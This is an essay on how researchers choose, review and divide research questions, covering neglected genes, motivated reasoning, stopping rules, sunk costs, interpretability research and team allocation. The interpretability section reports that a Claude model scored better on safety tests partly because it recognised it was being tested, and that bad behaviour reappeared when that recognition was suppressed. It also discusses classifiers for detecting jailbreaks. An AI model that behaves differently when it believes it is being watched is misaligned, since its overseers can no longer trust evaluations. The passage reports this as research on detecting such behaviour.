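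A follow-up study, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024), suggests that neglected genes drop out when researchers choose which results to highlight. It looked at 148 studies that had measured the activity of many genes at once. Together, the experiments flagged 18,295 genes, but the papers' titles and abstracts mentioned only 161, most of them already well studied. A steep drop was unavoidable because no abstract could list thousands of genes, but limited space doesn't explain why researchers kept choosing familiar ones.

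Those authors may be wrong about what readers reward. Since 2001, papers about less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers about popular ones. At times, papers about the least popular genes were three to four times as likely to be among the most cited as papers about the most popular ones. But Richardson and colleagues found no clear citation advantage or penalty for large-scale experiments like those in the 148 studies. The evidence is also only correlational. Scientists may publish on an obscure gene only when they have a striking result, in which case an ordinary result about one would receive fewer citations than these figures suggest.

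Existential-risk researchers often write for funders, forum readers and a few dozen colleagues as well as for journals. These readers may care more about a question's importance than journal editors do, which could reduce the drift towards questions that matter little. But a small group with shared assumptions can also increase it, by making a fashionable question seem like the obvious one to study.

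Ruth should worry if she can name the people who will enjoy her paper but not anyone who will use it. She can ask herself whether she'd still do the work if she could only send it, unsigned, to the legislative lawyer. If she wouldn't, approval is much of her motivation. She might still have good reason to publish, because a reputation could get her next proposal heard. But then she should count the paper as career building and limit the time she spends on it, instead of pretending the bill needs it.

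### Finding reasons for what one already enjoys

Gregory Lewis used an imagined conversation to explain what he called "surprising and suspicious convergence". Oliver tells Eleanor that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When she replies that she mainly wants to improve human welfare, he says that donating to the opera is the best way to do that too.

Eleanor has reason to be suspicious because the best option for one purpose is usually not the best for another, even when the two purposes tend to go together. Lewis gave two reasons. The first is that people at the extremes often sacrifice one quality for another. In the general population, fast runners tend to throw further, but elite runners and elite throwers train differently. The second is chance. Many charities are nearly as good for the arts as the opera, so one of them will probably do better on everything else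 that affects welfare.

Suppose Ruth has 100 possible research questions, and her interest in them has a correlation of 0.3 with their importance. If both follow bell curves, the most important question will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in importance. The most interesting question will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in interest, but only about 0.75 (0.3 × 2.5) above the mean in importance. The chance that the same question is both the most interesting and the most important is about 5 per cent.

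Convergence isn't always suspicious. Lewis listed three conditions that make an innocent explanation more likely:

- **Few options.** If Ruth had only two questions, the more interesting one would be the more important about 60 per cent of the time.
- **A strong correlation.** At 0.9 instead of 0.3, the most interesting of 100 questions would average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in importance.
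- **Extreme outliers.** If a few questions are far ahead of the rest, one of them is more likely to come first on both measures.

A reader of Lewis's essay recalled another innocent explanation, that one fact can produce several advantages. Animals use much of their food to move and think instead of growing meat, so it isn't a strange coincidence if eating plants takes less land and water as well as causing less suffering. Ruth's legal experience explains her hunches about the bill in this way, but not her interest in space.

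Weaker claims also need less explaining. Oliver could reasonably say that the opera is good for the arts and has some benefit for welfare. Ruth could say that her favourite question is probably more important than average, which would be true about 78 per cent of the time on these numbers.

Lewis noticed that people who are already committed to a project and then accept a new goal, such as protecting the long-term future, typically keep their plans and find new reasons for them. They point out that the project helps the new goal a little and say that working on the goal directly would be very speculative, but they don't check whether the project's effects on that goal are any less speculative.

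If Ruth suspects herself of this, she can check what else her reason implies. Suppose she says that the space question matters because early property rules could last for millennia. She should then prefer the version of the question that would do most to improve those rules, which is probably the one about asteroid claims. If she still wants to design parliaments for distant colonies, the durability of early rules wasn't her real reason.

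Lewis thought a biased person could still be right, as Oliver might be about the opera. He recommended that Eleanor usually keep talking to Oliver, partly because she might be wrong about the bias. The head of a charity organisation replied that people who work on a cause often have to defend it in public debates. They may be presenting the best case on request, though doing this repeatedly could also persuade them. Lewis admitted that he had made suspicious arguments for global poverty as a cause, and he doubted that he had decided to stay in medicine on the merits.

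Ruth can still use her interest to make a shortlist. If she takes the ten questions that interest her most and correctly picks the most important, its importance will average about 2 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the best of all 100. In practice, she will judge importance imperfectly. If her judgement has a correlation of 0.5 with true importance, she can expect about 1.25 standard deviations whether she starts from the shortlist or the full list, so she loses almost nothing by starting with what she enjoys. But this assumes that enjoying a question doesn't make her think it more important, which is the bias Lewis warned about.

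### Three researchers for every advocate

A whole field could drift as well. According to the post with the marathon example, this had happened in American AI governance, where too many people were writing papers and too few were telling politicians about the risks.

The author counted staff from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, classing people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers and people with titles such as "government relations associate" or "communications director" as advocates. Managers and support staff counted partly as each. This gave 202.5 full-time equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

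The count left out government employees, most professors, technical researchers and people who recruit or raise funds for the field. It also left out the ten staff of the author's advocacy group, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund the group and its staff would probably soon need other jobs. If all ten counted as advocates, the ratio would fall to about 3.1. The author didn't publish the list of names, so readers can't easily check how the titles were sorted. The group's funding problems gave the author a reason to think that advocacy gets too little money.

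The case for moving people from research to advocacy rests mainly on how few advocates there are to use the research. One surveyor can help a thousand builders, but a full-time surveyor is wasted on a site with two. The author put politicians' own decisions at level zero, advocacy at level one, drafting laws at level two, comments on other people's proposals at level three and general theory at level four. On this view, much governance research sits at level three or four, with fewer than 60 advocates to use it. The author had also met congressional staff who lacked basic facts that they could have learned without any new research. At least five offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers.

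A reader who agreed with much of this replied that research still seemed very important because the field doesn't yet have good enough answers. Whether it does seems to be the main crux. If advocates already know what to ask for, more papers add little, but if they're asking for the wrong law, more advocates could make things worse. The less time there is before dangerous AI arrives, the more sense it makes to act on the answers that exist.

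Another reader liked the main argument but doubted the levels. One problem with the levels is that counting them is a poor substitute for finding out who will use the work. Ruth's project, for example, would be level three because it analyses an existing proposal, yet the person drafting the bill has asked for it.

Research can also help many people at once. If 60 advocates each achieve one unit of impact a year, a researcher who becomes an equally good advocate adds one more unit. To match that, a year of research would have to make all 60 about 1.7 per cent more effective. One good paper could do this, especially if it stopped them all from promoting a harmful bill. But for 200 researchers to match it on average, their combined work would have to more than quadruple what the advocates achieve, which is hard to believe.

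The post makes a fairly strong case against the average paper if research helps only by supporting these advocates. But research may also help companies, foreign governments or the future advisers whom Dafoe had in mind. The author accepted that research can bring credibility and connections but thought another advocate would usually be worth more. A researcher who is bad at persuading strangers would add less than a full unit of advocacy, and the author describes the best advocates as typically extroverted.

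The count is more than a year old, and it doesn't settle what Ruth should do with her fellowship. Whichever side is right, it would suit her to follow the post's suggestion that someone who spends four weeks on a paper should spend another eight hours getting it to a person who can make a decision.

### Dismissing a question too quickly

In the invented numbers above, interest correlates positively with importance, so someone worried about drift would be overcorrecting if they treated enjoyment as evidence against a question. If Ruth crossed out her favourite question just because she enjoyed it, she would usually be discarding one that was more important than average.

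She can test for this by imagining that reporting forms fascinated her and star systems bored her. If reporting would then seem less important, she has been treating its dullness as a sign of its importance.

Abstract questions can be worth researching even when they are several steps from a decision. Each step lowers the chance that an answer will be used, but the gain may be large enough to make up for it. The philosophy of causation was a weak choice for Ruth because it had a 0.4 per cent chance of changing only one deadline. If the same work had a 0.4 per cent chance of changing how every country assigns blame for AI accidents, it might be well worth doing.

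Unfashionable questions can suffer when a whole field dismisses them. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted theory. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for several years, and he won the Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. But people remember Shechtman because he was right, and a field's hostility is often deserved. Researchers whose question is dismissed therefore have reason to ask critics for their argument, and to discount the dismissal if the only argument is that nobody works on such things.

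Being neglected doesn't make a question important either. Richardson and colleagues built a tool for finding understudied genes and used an early version in their work on ageing. One neglected gene led them to the idea that long genes become less active as animals age, which they published in December 2022. Two other groups published the same finding within three months. Although the gene was neglected, others were working towards the same discovery, so by Bostrom's measure Richardson and colleagues brought it forward by only a few weeks.

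## Reviewing the choice during the work

Ruth could drift without noticing, or events could make her question less important while she works on it. To catch either problem early, she can write a short note at the start and reread it on fixed dates.

### A note for the first day

The note should say why the question matters, what would end the project and when the researcher will review it. Ruth's might read: "The lawyer needs evidence by 1 February on whether to shorten the 15-day deadline. I'll stop if the parties settle on a deadline, or if fewer than 3 of the first 30 aviation notices show what anyone did in response. I'll review the project on 31 October, 30 November and 4 January."

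She should set the stopping rule before she sees the records, because disappointing results are easy to explain away. If only one of the 30 notices shows a response, she'll be tempted to read 30 more, and then to try another country. She can break the rule for a good reason, but she should have to write the reason down.

At each review, Ruth writes the question she is now working on from memory, and only then compares it with the note. She has four options:

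| What Ruth finds on 30 November | What she does |
|---|---|
| The records show responses and the lawyer still wants the answer | Continue |
| The aviation records are good, but she has no time for other industries | Narrow the question to aviation |
| The parties have agreed on 15 days and now disagree about which agency gets the reports | Change the question |
| The committee has dropped the bill | Stop |

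If a project becomes pointless at a random time, it will continue for about two more weeks on average with monthly reviews, and about six with quarterly reviews. Each review takes only an hour or two. Someone working on a distant macrostrategy question may have nothing new to report each month, but can still ask whether the main argument holds up against the latest criticism.

### Karnofsky's page about charities

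Reviews are harder when the goal is unclear. In *The Wicked Problem Experience*, Karnofsky defines *wicked problems* as vaguely defined problems where he doesn't know exactly what he is trying to do or how he'll know when he has done it. His example is a page he sat down to write in 2007, after founding GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld, to explain what its charity recommendations meant.

He first wrote that GiveWell had looked for the charity that saves the most lives per dollar. That claim was too strong, since he couldn't compare his top charity with cancer research, and the evidence for the charity came from its own internal reports. He then wrote that GiveWell had emailed 107 organisations, heard back from 59, picked 12 finalists and liked one of them best. This was true, but he couldn't see why anyone would want to read it.

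His third version was that the top charities were the ones with verifiable, demonstrated impact. To defend it, he decided to check the websites of the 48 organisations that hadn't replied. He got through six in the first hour and expected to finish in eight hours. But one water charity's site cited research on wells, and two weeks later he was still reading studies and had covered only ten more charities. He gave himself a week to finish, and by the end of it he had covered 60 per cent of the list.

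Karnofsky later decided that he had been trying to prove points he could have avoided by rewording the page. He reconstructed the story from memory and warns that it probably isn't literally accurate, but it suggests why a review should begin by restating the question. He could have shown progress by pointing to the charities he had ticked off, but restating his question would have made him explain why a page about GiveWell's recommendations needed a review of research on wells.

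### Four useful vices

In *Useful Vices for Wicked Problems*, Karnofsky recommends laziness, impatience, hubris and self-preservation. His advice is for people who are already careful and open-minded, and who tend to set themselves impossible standards. He would give most people very different advice.

**Laziness** means dropping sub-questions. If one is hard to resolve, the researcher can change the main claim so it no longer depends on the answer. At GiveWell, Karnofsky would ask colleagues whether they wanted to spend another 100 hours on a question or write their best guess in a few sentences and list the question for later. He also looks for the lowest standard of rigour worth reaching, and measures rigour by how many hours a critic would need to show that the conclusion is badly wrong or overconfident. He thinks GiveWell did much better with donors once a smart but uninformed critic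 would have needed about ten hours to do that. Ruth may need a higher standard, because the lobbyists who read her evidence will know the industry.

Karnofsky advises people working on wicked problems to be impatient, in the sense of interrupting themselves. He recommends avoiding flow, the state of being completely absorbed in a task, because rethinking the goal is one of the most productive things they can do and people rarely do it while absorbed. He suggests working from a full outline of the argument almost from the start, and returning to it as soon as a section fails. When a passage is difficult, he writes the shortest version he can, since marking a gap "to do" makes it hard to see how much work remains.

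He also recommends re-estimating the finishing date from the current pace. Suppose Ruth has 12 sub-questions and the first three took her five weeks. At that pace the other nine will take 15 weeks, but she has only about 12 and a half weeks before 1 February, so she should drop two of them.

The advice about flow conflicts with a common argument for curiosity, that interested people work longer. Ruth was probably in a flow state during her six happy hours on the space question, and she produced an essay that misread the main treaty. But some tasks, such as checking a proof or coding 30 accident reports, need unbroken concentration, and their goals won't change within a few hours. She could let herself become absorbed in those and stop to think between them. Karnofsky bases the advice on his own experience and his teammates', so it's hard to say how well it works for others.

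**Hubris** here means skipping research done only to make the work look impressive. Karnofsky suggests assuming that your view is worth sharing and explaining why you already hold it. One of his reasons is that people wouldn't have felt drawn to write something worthless. This reason is weak because people often feel drawn to questions that matter little, so Ruth should assume her view is worth sharing only after her question has passed a separate test of importance.

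Hubris also makes missed deadlines less upsetting. GiveWell planned to publish recommendations for five causes by Thanksgiving 2007, but the first appeared on 6 December and the last in about May. Karnofsky now treats an early deadline as a "deadline to have a better deadline", meaning that by then he should know enough to set a realistic one.

**Self-preservation** means avoiding heroic efforts. A project may be late because its schedule was never possible, and a sprint could leave the researcher exhausted and still far from finished. Dread of the next step can also be a sign that the step is a bad idea. Karnofsky prefers to make a little progress on 95 per cent of days and in every week. Ruth has a real deadline, though, so if she falls behind she should send the lawyer a shorter answer on time.

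### The most informative step first

A review is more useful if the researcher has already done the steps most likely to show that the project should be abandoned. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends ordering steps by how much information each gives per unit of time. He made little progress for over a year before he worked this way, and afterwards finished a project about every four months, though he had also changed other things.

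One of his methods gives each step a failure rate:

failure rate = −ln(s) / t

Here s is the chance that the step succeeds, t is how long it takes, and ln is the natural logarithm. The steps with the highest rates come first. Ruth's numbers might look like this, where success means that the project can go on:

| Step | Chance of success | Hours | Failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the lawyer whether the deadline is still open | 0.9 | 1 | 0.105 |
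| Check whether a sample of notices shows what happened next | 0.6 | 16 | 0.032 |
| Compare the statutes in three industries | 0.95 | 160 | 0.0003 |

If Ruth starts with the statutes, there is a 46 per cent chance that one of the other steps will fail and make those 160 hours useless. She will be tempted to start there anyway, because she is a lawyer and knows she can do that part. If she stops at the first failure, she'll spend about 102 hours on average in the order shown, and about 176 in the reverse order.

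Ruth can often get most of the information from a step without finishing it, which Steinhardt calls *de-risking*. For example, she might read one statute for two hours to see whether the comparison will work. He also warns that one failed attempt is weak evidence against a whole approach. If she finds nothing in the sample of notices, she should find out why before she gives up on aviation, since she may have picked a year when the form had no question about what happened next.

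The formula assumes that a failing step is equally likely to reveal itself at any moment. If failures appear only at the end of a step, the best order can change. Steinhardt compares a half-hour task that has a 90 per cent chance of success with a four-hour task that has a 40 per cent chance. The failure rates slightly favour starting with the long task. If failures appear only at the end, starting with the short task is better, because it saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for starting with the long one. He admits that people can't estimate such chances precisely, so Ruth should trust only large differences.

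### Ignoring the months already spent

Suppose Ruth's colleague Tom has spent eight months studying how inspectors could verify a limit on AI training, and has four months of work left. He now has a 0.6 chance of reaching a usable answer. When he began, he thought a usable answer had a chance of 0.1 of changing a decision, and a changed decision would be worth 1,000 units. Governments have since abandoned the talks where they would have used the answer, so he lowers the chance of changing a decision from 0.1 to 0.02.

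Tom could instead start a six-month project worth 30 units. He leaves out f, the share of the gain that would be lost by waiting for someone else, because he thinks it is the same for both projects.

Current project: 0.6 × 0.02 × 1000 = 12 units, or 3 a month

New project: 30 units, or 5 a month

He should switch, because over the next year he would get 60 units if he moved now and kept finding projects as good as the new one, compared with 52 if he finished the old one first. The eight months he has already spent affect the calculation only because they raised his chance of an answer and shortened the remaining work.

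For the same reason, a researcher should rarely abandon a nearly finished project that still matters. If the chance of changing a decision had stayed at 0.1, Tom's project would be worth 60 units, or 15 a month, three times as much as the new one.

Switching also takes time. If Tom needs a month to hand over his notes and learn the new subject, the new project takes seven months and yields 4.3 units a month, still more than 3. Switching would be a mistake only if it took more than four months. His estimate of 30 units should already allow for doing weaker work in an unfamiliar field. It may still be too high, because he hasn't yet run into the new project's problems, but if switching took no time, he should move unless the project is worth less than 18 units.

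If his post ends in four months and nobody would continue the new project, he should finish the old one. He could also narrow the old project. If he could produce a short note worth 3 units in two weeks, a rate of 6 units a month, he should write it and then switch.

### DeepMind tests its own method

A Google DeepMind team faced a similar decision about a whole line of research. The team worked on *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal calculations, and had spent much of 2024 on *sparse autoencoders*.

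A language model turns text into long lists of numbers that people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hoped that each entry would match a recognisable concept. They mostly judged an autoencoder by how closely it reproduced the original numbers using only a few entries at a time. Nobody had a list of the model's true concepts to compare the dictionary with.

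In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team published the results of a more practical test. They reasoned that autoencoders should already make something new possible if they would eventually be useful for ambitious purposes. They tested them on detecting harmful requests, including those disguised with *jailbreaks*, prompts that bypass a model's safety training.

The other method was a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the list. The team expected the probe to do better on prompts like those in training. They thought a classifier using only a few dictionary entries might do better on new kinds of prompt, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They trained both on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

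The linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts, on a scale where 1 means always ranking a harmful prompt above a harmless one and 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. Classifiers that used about 20 entries could, and they did well on similar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders were also losing relevant information, since a linear probe using their reconstructed numbers scored about 0.05 lower on the new prompts.

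The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that only the harmless training examples contained questions. A classifier could have scored well just by looking for question marks. The team fixed this before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues said this result alone wouldn't have made them change direction, but other groups had reported similar failures. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match the autoencoders' apparent successes. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that study, describes several early results that seemed promising until the researchers searched hard for a strong rival method and the advantage disappeared. The researchers had wanted the autoencoders to do better, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

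Smith and colleagues concluded that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they outperformed other methods. The team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but kept using them as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour. They said that an important and tractable new direction, or significant progress on the method's main flaws, could lead them to raise that priority again.

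One reader thought the test was unfair because it began with a human concept, which a linear probe is almost ideal for finding. Autoencoders are supposed to reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. The team had already conceded that they were no longer sure even a perfect autoencoder should win this test. So the result is better evidence about detecting known dangers than about discovering unknown ones.

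### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had also given up the larger hope that the field would fully reverse-engineer AI models, according to Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in July 2025. In December, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the whole team had made this change, and urged others to follow.

In the post, the team said it thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 and would have progressed much faster with practical tests. Its autoencoders had reproduced the original numbers more and more closely, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant for anything the team cared about.

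Under the new approach, a project has a *North Star*, a goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a *proxy task*, a test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy task is good only if success on it would convince the team that they had moved closer to the North Star. Researchers try the simplest methods first.

In the post's main example, Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of bad behaviour had fallen to zero, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the bad behaviour returned in about 8 per cent of cases. The best results came from a pattern derived from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which the autoencoders didn't beat.

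Google DeepMind still lets researchers follow their curiosity in an area likely to be useful, such as worrying behaviour in real models, without choosing a proxy task first. They should set a time limit, which the team tries to keep to two weeks, and ask every few days whether they've found anything. At the end, ideally with someone from outside the project, they look for a test that could show the insight is real. If they can't find a test, they may extend the time once and should then move on.

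A short limit will end some good projects. If 60 per cent of good projects and 10 per cent of bad ones show promise within two weeks, a strict two-week limit keeps only those. Allowing one two-week extension raises the shares kept to 84 per cent of good projects and 19 per cent of bad ones. This assumes that a slow start doesn't lower a project's chance of showing promise in the next two weeks, so the real benefit of an extension is probably smaller.

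The post describes a successful project that a two-week limit with one extension might have stopped. The project, with Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and went a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found a pattern linked to the model's usual helpful character, which suggested ways to make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because it has excellent research taste and early access to new models, which most readers lack.

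### Objections and later work

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a critic argued, as Polanyi had, that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries, so asking how research will have an impact steers people away from them. The critic said Newton and Darwin would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another commenter replied that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that created the danger, and was reluctant to encourage more people to follow their curiosity.

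The team accepts that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team argues only that the field already does too much of it because researchers enjoy it. *Exploit or Explore?*, a study of how scientific labs divide their resources, supports keeping some undirected work. In its simulations, labs that never explored would have produced substantially less work and received far fewer citations. This finding does not justify exploring without a date to stop.

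*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which a researcher at OpenAI posted days after the team's announcement, defends the goal of full understanding. It mainly argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future AI if people know why it works. It also argues that ambitious work does get feedback. Researchers can test whether the parts they have identified explain a behaviour by disabling everything else. In 2022, explaining one simple behaviour took more than two dozen large components. The OpenAI researchers can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller ones, though in models they built to be easy to understand.

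The two sides disagree about what counts as progress. Google DeepMind wants results on practical tasks, while the ambitious researchers accept better explanations of small models as a step towards explaining large ones. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, warns that a focus on practical scores will displace work on understanding, because only work that beats simpler methods will continue.

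*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has strengthened the team's complaint about how people measured autoencoders. In a test on artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs did well on the usual measure, accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features they were supposed to find.

Other researchers are still working on the method. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines the tests used to compare autoencoders, and *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (September 2026) proposes a repair for one popular design. This makes the team's decision less risky, because the team can return to autoencoders if someone else fixes the main flaws.

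## Dividing questions among a team

Ruth has so far chosen only for herself. A research team's leader has a different problem, because the question that suits one person best may do more good if a colleague works on it.

### Ana and Ben

Suppose Ana and Ben work at a small institute that wants answers to two questions. These invented figures show how much each of them would produce in a year, with fit and interest already factored in.

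| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 8 |
| Ben | 9 | 2 |

Ana and Ben would both do their best work on question 1. If they both take it and the second answer adds nothing to the first, the institute gets 10 units. If Ana takes question 1 because she is better at it than Ben, and he takes question 2, the institute gets 12. If they swap, it gets 8 + 9 = 17.

Ana is better than Ben at both questions, but she leads him by only 1 unit on question 1 and by 6 on question 2. Question 2 is her *comparative advantage*, the work in which her lead over her colleagues is largest. Ben's is question 1, where he trails her by less. Moving Ana from question 1 to question 2, and Ben from question 2 to question 1, lowers her output by 2 units and raises his by 7.

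Now suppose Ana loses interest in question 2. Ben still produces 9 units, so the swap beats the original 12 as long as Ana produces more than 3 of her 8 units. If boredom halves her output to 4, the total is 13 and the swap is still better. If her output falls to 2, the total is 11 and they should swap back.

Boredom could also make her leave. If the institute would lose 20 units from her departure, making her 25 percentage points more likely to leave by giving her the dull question would cancel the swap's gain of 5 units.

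The institute doesn't need very accurate estimates of importance to get this right. If question 1 were twice as important as the institute thought, the swap would yield 26 units instead of 22. Ana should keep question 1 only if the institute has underestimated its importance relative to question 2 by more than a factor of six. That leaves a lot of room for error, although expert ratings can be wrong by more.

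Mistakes about how well people would do matter more here. If Ben would produce only 4 units on question 1, the swap gains nothing. Ben wants question 1, so he has a reason to exaggerate how good he'd be at it, and Ana has a reason to play down how good she'd be at question 2. Their manager should ask someone who has seen both of them work.

In a team of six with six questions, there are 720 ways to assign one question to each person. A computer can compare them in an instant, but the manager would have to supply 36 estimates, one for each person on each question. It's easier to start from what people want to do and ask whether any two of them should swap. This will miss some improvements that need three people to move at once.

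### Kitcher's chemists

A team can also divide up the approaches to a single question. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists who all want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or guess at the structure and build toy models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with X-rays, so nobody builds models. In Kitcher's story only the models would have worked, so the chemists still don't know the structure.

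Each chemist chose the more promising method, but the tenth person on X-rays adds much less than the first person on models would. Kitcher considered a case in which the chance that n people succeed with a method is:

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort, and k is how quickly it responds to extra people. To keep the algebra simple, he assumed that the two methods can't both succeed. If N people are available, the best number to put on the more promising method is:

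n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

If this comes to more than N, everyone should use that method. As an invented example, suppose there are ten chemists, k is 0.3, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. The formula assigns about six people to X-rays and four to models.

| On X-rays | On models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 57% |
| 8 | 2 | 68% |
| 6 | 4 | 71% |

Dividing the work helps less when there are few people. With two chemists, both should use X-rays, which gives them a 27 per cent chance of success, compared with 23 per cent if they split up. On these numbers, one chemist should build models only if there are at least four in total. Many macrostrategy questions have fewer than four researchers.

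Kitcher also asked what would lead anyone to choose the less promising method. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. When all ten chemists use X-rays, each has a 5.7 per cent chance of the prize. The first to switch to models would have a 7.8 per cent chance. Chemists have a reason to keep switching until eight use X-rays and two use models, so selfish chemists do better as a group than high-minded ones who all use the best method. Kitcher thought that perseverance and personal loyalties could sometimes help in the same way.

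The prize may not work if a method needs several people to produce results. A lone chemist who switches would achieve almost nothing, so nobody wants to go first. Kitcher's solution was a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. An institute could do the same for a neglected approach by hiring three people to work on it together.

Kitcher's historical examples include Joseph Priestley, who kept defending the phlogiston theory of combustion after nearly every other chemist had given it up, and Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. Priestley was wrong and du Toit was right, but Kitcher thought science was better off for having both of them. That could be true even if others judged the evidence more reasonably than either of them did. A researcher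 can also pursue an approach without believing it's the most likely to succeed.

He made an exception for cases where people need to act soon. Suppose one theory has a 60 per cent chance of being true and its rival has 40 per cent. A community that puts everyone on the likelier theory gains 10 units if that theory is true and loses 10 if it's false, for an average gain of 2. If the community divides its members between the two, it has a 50 per cent chance of settling the dispute, which is worth 6 units, for an average gain of 3, so it should divide. But if settling the dispute later is worth only 3 units because the decision can't wait, dividing gains an average of 1.5 and the community should put everyone on the likelier theory.

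Kitcher's argument doesn't give Ruth a reason to work on her space question. His chemists all want the same answer, and the person building models has a real chance of finding it. Studying the government of distant star systems is not another way to work out a good reporting deadline. Kitcher mentioned the problem of dividing people between fields but left it for later work. His argument does support having someone test an unpopular answer to an important question, such as the claim that reporting deadlines do more harm than good.

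He also left out differences in talent and interest, which the example with Ana and Ben was meant to show, and he assumed that chemists know each method's chances and can recognise a correct answer. Macrostrategy researchers usually can't do either. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, proposes a different one, in which scientists have to learn by exploring how much each approach will yield. A review article, *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, argues that many of the benefits come from differences among the researchers. If that's right, a team whose members think alike may gain little from letting them choose freely.

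### The Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 and gave its researchers unusual freedom. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) describes an organisation with very few planning meetings, where people met mostly to discuss ideas. According to Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, researchers had no duty to teach and felt less and less pressure to publish in traditional ways.

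That freedom depended on funding. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom and relied partly on grants for particular topics. During an EU-funded project on human enhancement, staff produced what the grant required while trying to protect time for the questions they cared most about. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of the early research may have been done more to satisfy grants than to advance the mission. Funding grew after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and staff could then set up their own subgroups with wide autonomy.

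FHI had few formal plans, but it discussed its priorities regularly. By 2016 it promised on its website to pursue questions that were critically important, unduly neglected, and open to at least some useful new insight. Around 2010 it began to wind down its work on cognitive enhancement because AI and catastrophic risks looked more important. This change didn't bind everyone, and Sandberg continued some related research. Some of the best work was unplanned. *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a book on existential risk and grew into a separate book.

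The institute controlled its research partly through its choice of people. It hired them for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent. Short contracts let it take chances on unusual candidates, but a researcher who will soon need a new contract has a reason to avoid slow projects.

Sandberg thinks FHI was right to work on topics before they became fashionable and to mix disciplines. He concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. The two main failures he lists are that FHI neglected its relationship with the university and didn't replace its informal structure gracefully as it grew to about 40 people.

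Ough's account is harsher about management. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter in which he called Bostrom a bad delegator and said Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. By then the philosophy faculty had frozen FHI's hiring and fundraising, and FHI closed in 2024. The closure suggests that researchers who are free to ignore administration still need somebody to do it well, though it is weak evidence of whether FHI's researchers chose good questions.

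### Rethink Priorities, GovAI and Forethought

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that tries to influence funders and other decision-makers, said in a public question-and-answer session in December 2020 that donors could restrict their money to one cause, such as animal welfare or the long-term future. It expected to do more work on a cause if it received more money restricted to that cause. For work on the long-term future in 2021, it had about $121,000 in restricted funds and wanted at least $403,000 more. It could also draw on about $273,000 in unrestricted funds. These figures don't show how much of the research funders commissioned, because a donor can restrict money to a cause without commissioning a particular study.

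Researchers at Rethink Priorities also described how they choose among their own ideas. One asks whether he'd still be excited about an idea in six months, then checks whether other people are excited too. Another describes an idea aloud to a few people, writes a rough draft if they think it's promising, and polishes the draft only if the next readers agree. When one of his ideas turned out to be unimportant, he still wrote it up briefly so that nobody else would waste time on it and anyone who disagreed could check his reasoning.

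GovAI began as a programme within FHI and left Oxford in 2021. It now expects its Research Fellows to advance its core research priorities under the guidance of a senior colleague, but gives them a lot of say over their projects. To check importance before hiring, it requires applicants to submit a proposal with a well-reasoned path to impact, and those who advance far enough in the process must write an agenda for their first two years. Under an earlier listing, GovAI's *Research Fellows*, fellows were expected to set their own agenda with guidance from the team. The newer wording puts more emphasis on shared priorities, but the change may only reflect who wrote the advertisement.

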